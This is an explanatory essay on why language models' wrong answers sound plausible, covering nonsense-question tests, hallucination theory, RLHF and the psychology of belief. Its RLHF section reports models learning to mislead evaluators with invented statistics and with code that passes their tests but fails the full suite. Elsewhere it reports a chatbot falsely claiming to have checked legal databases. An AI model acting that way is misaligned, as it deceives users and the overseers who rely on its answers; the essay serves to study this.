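Nonsensical questions are a fairer test of whether a reply is wrong, because a grader can say in advance what a good reply would do. Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 several in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He started each session with five ordinary questions and their answers, a sample that OpenAI recommended. GPT-3 then correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered two when asked "How many eyes does my foot have?" It answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three "bonks" in a "quoit". When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

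Other questions had a less obvious false premise. When asked who was president of the United States in 1700, GPT-3 named William Penn, and for 1600 it named Queen Elizabeth I. The country did not exist yet, but Lacker thought these were good guesses in a sense, because each answer named a prominent ruler with some connection to America at about that time. A reader who knew little American history might accept Penn, though nobody would accept that a foot has eyes.

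Lacker acknowledged that the opening sample mattered. All five of its questions had straightforward answers, so a reply that rejected the question would have broken the pattern. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, tried an opening that described a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answered normal questions and responded to nonsense with "yo be real". With two examples of nonsense added, GPT-3 began to reject such questions.

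*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger trial with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsensical questions, missing only a question about the volume of a square. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Most of its mistakes on these involved facts it could not have known, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

Some of the errors suggest that GPT-3 was relying on superficial clues. It first called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, apparently because both examples that began with "How" were nonsensical. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt fixed this. GPT-3 also rejected a sensible question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, after an example of nonsense had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

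Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, he added "I don't know" as a third reply, for meaningful questions that the model couldn't answer. GPT-3 still said "yo be real" when he asked whether there were as many muses as planets in the solar system. The question is odd but meaningful, and the answer is no, because there are nine muses and eight planets. GPT-3 said "I don't know" when asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco or whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It answered seven questions and got five right. Davis judged that it was sorting the questions better than chance but not reliably, and noted that the sample was very small.

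The "yo be real" results show that GPT-3 could detect some nonsense when the prompt included a warning to look for it. The warning also made the task easier. Nonsensical questions are rare in ordinary writing, so a model normally needs strong evidence to treat one as nonsense. With the warning, a weak clue may be enough, such as two words that seldom appear together.

### Nonsense and false premises in 2026

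People don't usually warn chatbots that a question may be nonsense. BullshitBench tests how they respond without a warning. Its second version has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real terminology but make no sense. One is about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, a quantity that does not exist. Three AI judges decide whether each reply clearly rejects the question, partly challenges it or accepts the nonsense.

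Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for models available by early 2026. The share of replies that clearly rejected the nonsense ranged from 2% to 91%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 48%. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help, and it made results worse for several model families.

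An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the scores conflate whether a model notices the nonsense with whether it refuses to play along. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, observed that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term but then offered a way to measure it, and all three judges gave it zero. A keyword search found explicit signs of such awareness in about 6% of the replies that the judges had classed as accepting nonsense. Giving those replies partial credit would raise no developer's average by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the missing credit explains little of the gap between models. The critique also concedes that the strict rule is defensible, because a user who receives a method for scoring fiduciary intensity may well end up believing in it.

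Davis's worry about oddity applies here too. All 100 questions are nonsensical, so a model that objected to every unusual question would get a perfect score. A test also needs sensible questions, and *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) includes them in a study of a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, at least 42 percentage points more than any of the three small models compared with it. It wrongly declined fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions. The model therefore objected to too few false premises, but showed no sign of objecting to questions indiscriminately.

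False premises are also hard to catch when nobody has designed them as a trap. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sampled 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of them rested on a false assumption. Five models' confidence in their answers did little to separate these from the sound questions, scoring between 0.49 and 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a model directly about the premises helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the premises of sound questions an average score of 0.93 and those of faulty ones 0.84.

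Using a larger model does not reliably solve this problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six widely used models on its full collection of more than 60,000 nonexistent concepts, and all six struggled to abstain reliably. Further tests on parts of the collection, which brought the total to 21 models, showed that larger models, reasoning models and subject-specific models often did worse than smaller general-purpose ones.

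*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment that added unsupported statements to problems. Models adopted the statements they could use to reach an answer and ignored others that were equally coherent but had no bearing on it. In a question about a shopping bill, for example, a model could use an invented discount but not an invented remark about the colour of the bag. Models are therefore most likely to accept a false premise when it appears to make the question answerable.

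## Why are language models' mistakes so often plausible?

Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, a stage called pretraining, and then tune it, often to give replies that people approve of. An answer is more likely to be correct if it resembles human writing or if people approve of it, but a false answer can also meet both conditions.

### Learning the form but not the fact

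Suppose a model has to complete a sentence that gives a stranger's birthday, and this birthday appears nowhere in its training text. The model has learned from millions of other dates that a birthday consists of a month and a day, and that April has 30 days, so it won't write "43 April" or "purple". Leaving out leap years, it has 365 well-formed answers to choose from, and nothing in its training favours the right one. If it picks a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and every wrong answer will be plausible.

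A language model could complete a sentence that calls for a date with "I don't know", but people seldom finish such a sentence that way. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post about this research, points out that in ordinary text a date nearly always comes next.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the published version of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that models would make mistakes even if their training text contained no errors. Real training text contains many errors, which should lead to more mistakes.

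A general proof is harder than the birthday example suggests, because a model can avoid mistakes entirely by always replying "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from error-free training text. Pretraining is meant to make a model match the whole range of what people write. Models that do either of these things match it badly, so the theorem has to be limited to models that match it reasonably well.

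### The bound

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test, called "Is it valid?", in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the source of the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. The theorem ties the model's mistakes in writing to its mistakes on the test:

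**err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ**

V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The table defines the other symbols and applies them to a world of 1,000 people, in which a model has learned how to write birthdays but hasn't learned anyone's birthday.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the world of 1,000 birthdays |
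|---|---|---|
| V | Valid statements | 1,000 true birthdays |
| E | Plausible errors | 364,000 false birthdays |
| p | The probabilities of statements in the source of the training text, with zero for every error | 1/1,000 for each true birthday |
| p̂ | The probabilities the model gives to statements | 1/365,000 for every birthday, true or false |
| err | The probability that the model writes an error | 364/365, or 99.73% |
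| errᵢᵢᵥ | The share of the test that the model gets wrong | 50% |
| δ | The difference between p̂ and p in the total probability of statements above the threshold | 0 |

Every statement in this world has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model marks every statement as an error. It is wrong about all the true birthdays, which make up half the test. The bound is therefore twice 50%, minus 1,000/364,000, or 99.73%, which is almost exactly the model's real error rate.

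The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold counts as a mistake on the test and makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model writes that statement with probability greater than 1/|E|, so the statement adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the test errors.

Below the threshold, the test mistakes are true statements that the model rejects. Because the training source contains no errors, the total probability it assigns below the threshold is twice these mistakes' share of the test. The model assigns the same total probability to this region, to within δ. Little of that can go to true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false ones.

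The term δ measures calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements. For a model that only repeats its training text, δ is large whenever that text leaves out many true statements, because the model gives those statements no probability, and so the bound does not require it to make errors.

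### Facts that appear once

The bound depends on how much a model hasn't learned, which Kalai and colleagues estimate by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear only once in its training text, but their number is a clue to how many never appeared. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Likewise, a large number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text suggests that many more are missing from it.

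The exact result covers facts with no pattern, each with a single right answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

**err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here sr (the "singleton rate") is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million training examples, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% means an error rate of at least 18%, less δ. This error rate assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

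In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models on film records that list an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models chose each entry based only on the one before it. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. These models show on a small scale how plausible errors arise. Each pair of neighbouring entries comes from a real record, but the whole can describe a film that doesn't exist.

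Miao and Kearns also tuned larger language models on short biographies. They deliberately made the models worse calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. This supports the theory's claim that calibration and hallucination are linked, but the strength of the link varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound to predict error rates.

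### Why grammar improves and birthdays don't

Almost every sentence a model reads teaches it something about grammar, because the same rules apply to other sentences, but learning a million birthdays reveals nothing about the next person's. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes this as a difference in VC dimension, which measures how many cases a family of rules could fit whatever the right answers were. Grammar has a short description and a relatively low VC dimension, while the dimension for birthdays grows with the number of people.

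Grammar mistakes can also come from a model that is too simple, and a better model removes them. The "trigram" models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can use only the words "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences about men and women are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, and readers will notice. A model that uses the whole sentence can choose "her" because the subject is "She".

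Counting letters is a more recent case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered either two or three. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and found the single D.

More text and better models therefore improve some kinds of output much more than others. Dou and colleagues saw no clear gain in grammar between smaller models and GPT-3, but current models rarely write broken sentences. They also rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear so often in training text. They still make errors about obscure people and events, and these are the errors a reader can't detect from the wording.

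Invented references fit this account less well. Scholars mention published work repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should be singletons, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues concede the point and suggest that the cause is how models store information, since a neural network is a less reliable record of titles than a database. That is a reasonable guess, but it means counting singletons can't explain one of the best-known kinds of plausible error.

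### Objections to the theory

The theorem's two sets, V and E, contain only plausible statements by assumption, so it shows that a model will make errors but not that they will be plausible. Kalai and colleagues note that the proof still works if nonsense is added as a third set and counted among the model's errors. The bound alone then doesn't rule out a model whose errors are all gibberish. The reason to expect plausible errors is that a model can learn some patterns but can't learn some facts.

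Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, which has no definition of truth apart from the source of the training text. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to that source, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is true. The 2026 version of the theory is less open to this criticism, because it defines valid statements separately and allows some of them to be missing from the source.

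Das and Srivastava also prove that being badly calibrated isn't enough to keep a model from hallucinating. Within the earlier framework, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whatever its calibration, and more data won't prevent this while it keeps producing such statements. Their proof assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. That assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen.

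*Paper close reading* doubts that random facts are the main reason for hallucinations. It covers only the abstract and introduction of the 2025 preprint, which answers some of its questions in later sections, but it gives a good example. A chatbot solving x² + 2x − 1 = 0 correctly reaches x + 1 = ±√2, then writes x = 1 ± √2 instead of −1 ± √2. Many people would call this a hallucination, and it looks quite convincing, but the model wasn't missing any fact. Kalai and colleagues allow for errors that come from poor models, but the birthday argument doesn't explain this one.

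Another question in the post is why leading models now hallucinate less if training itself creates pressure to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because a tuned model can decline to answer. They blame the errors that remain after tuning mainly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which encourage developers to build models that guess. *Paper close reading* proposes that errors also remain because the people and programs that grade answers during tuning can be fooled.

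### Training on approval

Many developers tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's replies, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. A false answer that raters would accept can score as high as a true one, while an obvious mistake lowers the score, so the training reduces mistakes that people notice more than those they miss.

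*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, had the passage but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, and 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The evaluators saw answers from before and after RLHF, weren't told which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

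The researchers tried two reward models on the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments for that task. The other came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two chatbots. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, an approach that roughly matched how their evaluators worked.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
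|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely increased. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions don't explain the rise. On the reading task after RLHF, evaluators accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

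The evaluators had not become careless after RLHF, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). But the model's answers had changed. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or supported its choice with irrelevant, made-up evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more persuasive. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

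The programs changed in a similar way. Before RLHF, faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward some passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the later program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. The later program was also harder to read, so the evaluator depended more on their own tests.

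When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect measure of quality caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, especially for such long passages. The effect may be much larger or smaller for current models and for people with more time. The programming reward was only a stand-in for human approval.

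RLHF can also make models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence in a 2025 preprint that RLHF and related methods have reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. That evidence limits what anyone should conclude from Wen and colleagues' findings, but doesn't contradict them. Raters can often recognise a conspiracy theory, so training on their approval should make it rarer, but they are much less likely to spot a false claim about a long passage they have had no time to read.

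### From non-answers to wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a similar change across whole families of models. They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, a project by an open group of scientists. The oldest, the GPT-3 models, came out in 2020, and the LLaMA models and two versions of GPT-4 came out in 2023. The models did additions, solved anagrams, answered questions about science and about the locations and sizes of cities, and carried out practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Each item came in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers.

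Zhou and colleagues classed each answer as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", meaning that the model had not really answered. In some avoidant replies, the model said that it didn't know or shouldn't say. In others, it had accidentally produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer.

Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided answering much less often. Avoidance shrank across the GPT-3 models, rose a little with GPT-3.5 and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The change was weaker but still clear in the LLaMA models. The untuned models had tended to produce text that didn't answer the question at all, while the tuned ones gave wrong answers that looked sensible.

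Much of the early models' avoidance was obvious failure rather than caution. A user who asks for the largest city near Toronto and gets a rambling non-answer knows to look elsewhere, but may not realize they need to if the model names the wrong city. When the tuned models avoided a question, they more often gave lack of knowledge as the reason. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, but it was too rare to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

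The models made more errors as questions got harder, but mostly didn't avoid answering more often. People who checked the answers often accepted incorrect ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. Their checks were reliable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking an answer takes little effort.

Training on human ratings can't fully explain this shift. Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern in the BLOOM models, which developers had tuned to follow instructions on many tasks without using human ratings. Learning that a question calls for a certain form of answer may be enough to turn a visible failure into a plausible error.

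These results are now dated. Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or use tools, and later models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini gave slightly fewer correct answers but far fewer wrong ones, because it often declined to answer.

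They also tested four leading models from 2025 on the same questions. They reported two scores, one that counted correct answers and one that also subtracted a point for each wrong answer. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers. The figures below are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
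|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | About 95% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | About 85% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | About 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | About 50% |

Zhou and colleagues also used the measure in the last column, but with different questions, so the figures don't show whether models have improved since 2023. When they didn't answer correctly, three of these four models still gave a wrong answer more often than they declined. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about half the time in such cases. Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined, yet it made slightly fewer errors overall because it got so many more questions right.

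*Paper close reading* repeated the birthday question with newer models in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both indicated that they didn't know when Kalai was born. DeepSeek's default model again invented a date three times in a row, but it said it didn't know once the prompt offered that as an option.

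## How much does plausibility tell us about truth?

When many of a model's false answers are plausible, knowing that an answer is plausible may say little about whether it is true. What matters is how often true answers sound plausible compared with false ones. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio:

**likelihood ratio = P(plausible | true) ÷ P(plausible | false)**

The first term is the share of true answers that a judge finds plausible, and the second is the share of false answers that the same judge finds plausible. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, a plausible answer is more likely to be true than an answer picked at random. If the ratio is 1, the judge's opinion gives no information about whether an answer is true.

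The likelihood ratio has to be combined with the base rate, the share of all answers that are true. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds that an answer is true before the check by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The table applies this rule to two invented models that each answer 1,000 questions.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 700 | 800 |
| True answers that sound plausible | 665 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
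| False answers that sound plausible | 120 of 300 (40%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.4 | 0.97 |
| Share of plausible answers that are true | 84.7% | 79.5% |
| Share of implausible answers that are true | 16.3% | 90.9% |

The odds that an answer from the older model is true start at 7 to 3. Multiplying by 2.4 gives about 5.5 to 1, so a plausible answer is true about 85% of the time, up from 70%. The newer model's odds start higher, at 4 to 1, but its plausible answers are true 79.5% of the time, slightly less than the 80% the judge would get by accepting every answer.

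A more generous judge wouldn't help much. Even if every true answer from the newer model sounded plausible, the share of plausible answers that were true would rise only to 80.3%, because nearly all the false ones would still sound plausible too.

The ratio depends on the model, the judge and the questions. It can change as developers train a model. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, evaluators accepted a larger share of wrong answers after RLHF than before.

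### Picking the most plausible candidate

Some systems generate several answers and keep the one that scores best. If the score measures plausibility, generating more candidates makes it more likely that the true answer is among them, but also that a false answer outscores it.

Suppose a judge picks the most plausible answer from a list that contains one true answer, and each false answer has a 10% chance of seeming more plausible than the true one. With one false answer on the list, the judge picks the true answer 90% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, this falls to 39% with nine false answers and to less than 1% with 49. The judge is equally good at comparing two answers in each case, but the answer picked from a long list is usually the most convincing of many false ones.

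Real comparisons are not independent. The judge will pick an obvious truth over almost any number of rivals, but may find most rivals more plausible than a surprising truth. The average success rate would therefore fall more slowly than in the example, but the successes would be concentrated on easy questions, where the judge needed the least help.

Longer lists do include the right answer more often. A model that gives the right answer on one attempt in five will produce it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. Whether the system gains overall depends on whether the answers with the highest scores are mostly true, which the average likelihood ratio doesn't measure. For a stranger's birthday, every date is equally plausible, so picking the most plausible candidate amounts to picking at random.

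### Added detail

Adding a claim to a statement can also make it more plausible while making it less probable. The longer statement is true only if the shorter one is, so it can't be more probable: P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose it.

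The students seem to have judged how well each option fitted the description. When other participants learned only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them ranked the options correctly.

Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% of 75 people rated her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake on a rating scale.

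A study of forecasts avoids the objection. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants, mostly professional analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the first to mean a suspension without an invasion.

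The effect is weaker when people count cases. When asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that asking about frequencies can make such biases disappear. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews their 1996 dispute and sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his wish to overturn the original findings.

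Counting may help partly because "probable" is ambiguous. In everyday speech it can mean something close to "plausible", and in that sense the students gave a reasonable answer about Linda. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in a bet that never used the word. Students could win $25 if their chosen sequence of colours came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence has a share of greens closer to the die's, but it contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses.

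Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how common the mistake is in ordinary life. For grading answers, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills in unknown facts, such as a motive, with guesses. The guesses make the case more coherent but less likely to be entirely true. Similarly, if a chatbot makes five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. ChatGPT's answer about Kalai's dissertation gave a title, a university and a year, and two of the three were wrong.

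The rule only compares a statement with a longer version of itself, so a detailed answer can still be more likely to be true than a different, vaguer answer from another source. A witness who volunteers details may well know more than one who is vague, because honest people tend to leave out what they don't know. Detail is much weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a model that fills in details whether or not it has learned them.

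### Ease of reading

People may also be more inclined to believe statements that are easy to take in. Psychologists call the reader's experience of this ease "processing fluency". It is distinct from the fluency of the text itself, though fluent text is usually easier to process.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in colours that were easy to read on a white background, such as blue and red, and others were in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow and light blue. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so it should not have affected their judgments. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

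The effect of reading ease on belief may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on an earlier experiment with colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

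Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and the evidence that it makes statements seem truer is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had encountered before as truer, by about 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The size of the effect varied considerably between studies. Repetition can even raise truth ratings for blatant falsehoods such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", although people still rate them as more false than true.

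These experiments used single statements, so they don't measure how much a chatbot's polished prose adds to its credibility. They do give a reason to suspect that people believe familiar claims more readily than they should, and language models learn from text that repeats some misconceptions often.

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that ease of processing is a valid cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. In their calculation, repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that an easily processed statement is true equals the base rate of true statements.

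This is a weak defence of the cue. Reber and Unkelbach work through a case in which 90% of familiar statements are true and people accept 60% of them, regardless of which are true. Those people judge 58% of the statements correctly. That is better than chance, the standard Reber and Unkelbach set, but someone who accepted every statement would be right 90% of the time. The high base rate explains this result, as it does for the newer model in the invented example.

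They also suggest that their calculation may underrate the cue. The Great Pyramid has only one true height but countless possible false ones, so people should meet the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and people find coherent material easier to process. Both points are reasonable for well-known facts, but they apply less to a model's errors about obscure people, where readers have met neither answer and the false one fits everything they know.

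People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants practised on statements they knew to be true or false. When all the easy-to-read ones were false, participants later tended to judge hard-to-read statements true more often than easy-to-read ones. So people might become more suspicious of a chatbot's fluent answers, but only after finding out that many of them were false.

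### Magnus on trusting chatbots

Readers have other ways of deciding whom to believe. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P. D. Magnus examines five methods people use to judge claims they find online, and argues that chatbots hinder all of them to some degree.

The simplest way to judge whether a claim is true is to rely on an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't serve as one, because it has a model of what people write and no independent model of the world. He discusses two American lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it couldn't do.

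Magnus considers a counterexample, a model trained only on records of Othello, the board game. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot is also trained on what people have written about the game and about Shakespeare's play, so any model it has of the game is only one part of its model of language.

Readers also judge answers by their style. Someone who writes like a physicist has probably studied physics, and will usually have learned some facts along with the vocabulary. A chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. An expert style used to be much more common in true answers about physics than in false ones, but chatbots have made it common in both, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

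Plausibility can be reason enough to believe what a person sincerely asserts, especially when little is at stake. Magnus argues that it isn't reason enough to believe a chatbot, because chatbots don't distinguish asserting something from guessing. That was a fair description of ChatGPT 3.5, which he used for his main example, but it is too sweeping for models that often say when they don't know. He does accept using plausibility "to discount the ridiculous". ChatGPT once told him that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that two of those names are wrong without knowing what the thesis says.

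Another strategy is to test a source on a subject the reader knows and then trust it on related subjects. Magnus calls this calibration, which is different from the calibration of a model's probabilities. It works with human experts because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. It is less reliable with a chatbot, because the facts a reader is likely to know are often the ones that appear most in training text. ChatGPT could give Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but a terrible one of the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a related label that appears in only a handful of papers.

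The last strategy is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. He sees little reason to involve the chatbot if the reader also consults traditional sources.

Magnus concedes that his survey of five methods doesn't rule out trusting chatbots, since readers may use other methods or combine these. One other method is to rely on a chatbot's measured accuracy. If the newer model in the invented example is right 80% of the time, readers have reason to give its answers some credence, however they sound. People trust thermometers in this way without supposing that thermometers care about the truth. Magnus objects that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. This limits how far a test result applies, but the result is still useful.

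Other philosophers also disagree about whether trust in generative AI is justified. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that trusting generative AI does not lead to knowledge because it is too unsafe a source. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, allows that it may sometimes be more rational to trust a chatbot than a person.

### Rejecting what sounds wrong

Implausibility is often much better evidence than plausibility. With the older model in the example, 84% of the implausible answers are false, and the judge finds them without looking anything up. Rejecting them removes 180 false answers, but also 35 true ones. Some faults are conclusive, such as two statements in an answer that contradict each other, since at least one must be false.

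How much plausibility tells us about truth depends heavily on the judge's knowledge. Suppose that an expert finds 99% of the newer model's true answers plausible but only 30% of its false ones. The likelihood ratio is now 3.3, and an answer that the expert finds plausible is true 93% of the time. When a less informed judge assessed the same model, the answers that seemed plausible were no better than average. An expert's sense of plausibility draws on years of facts and cases, so it is partly a check against knowledge, even when the expert doesn't consult a source.

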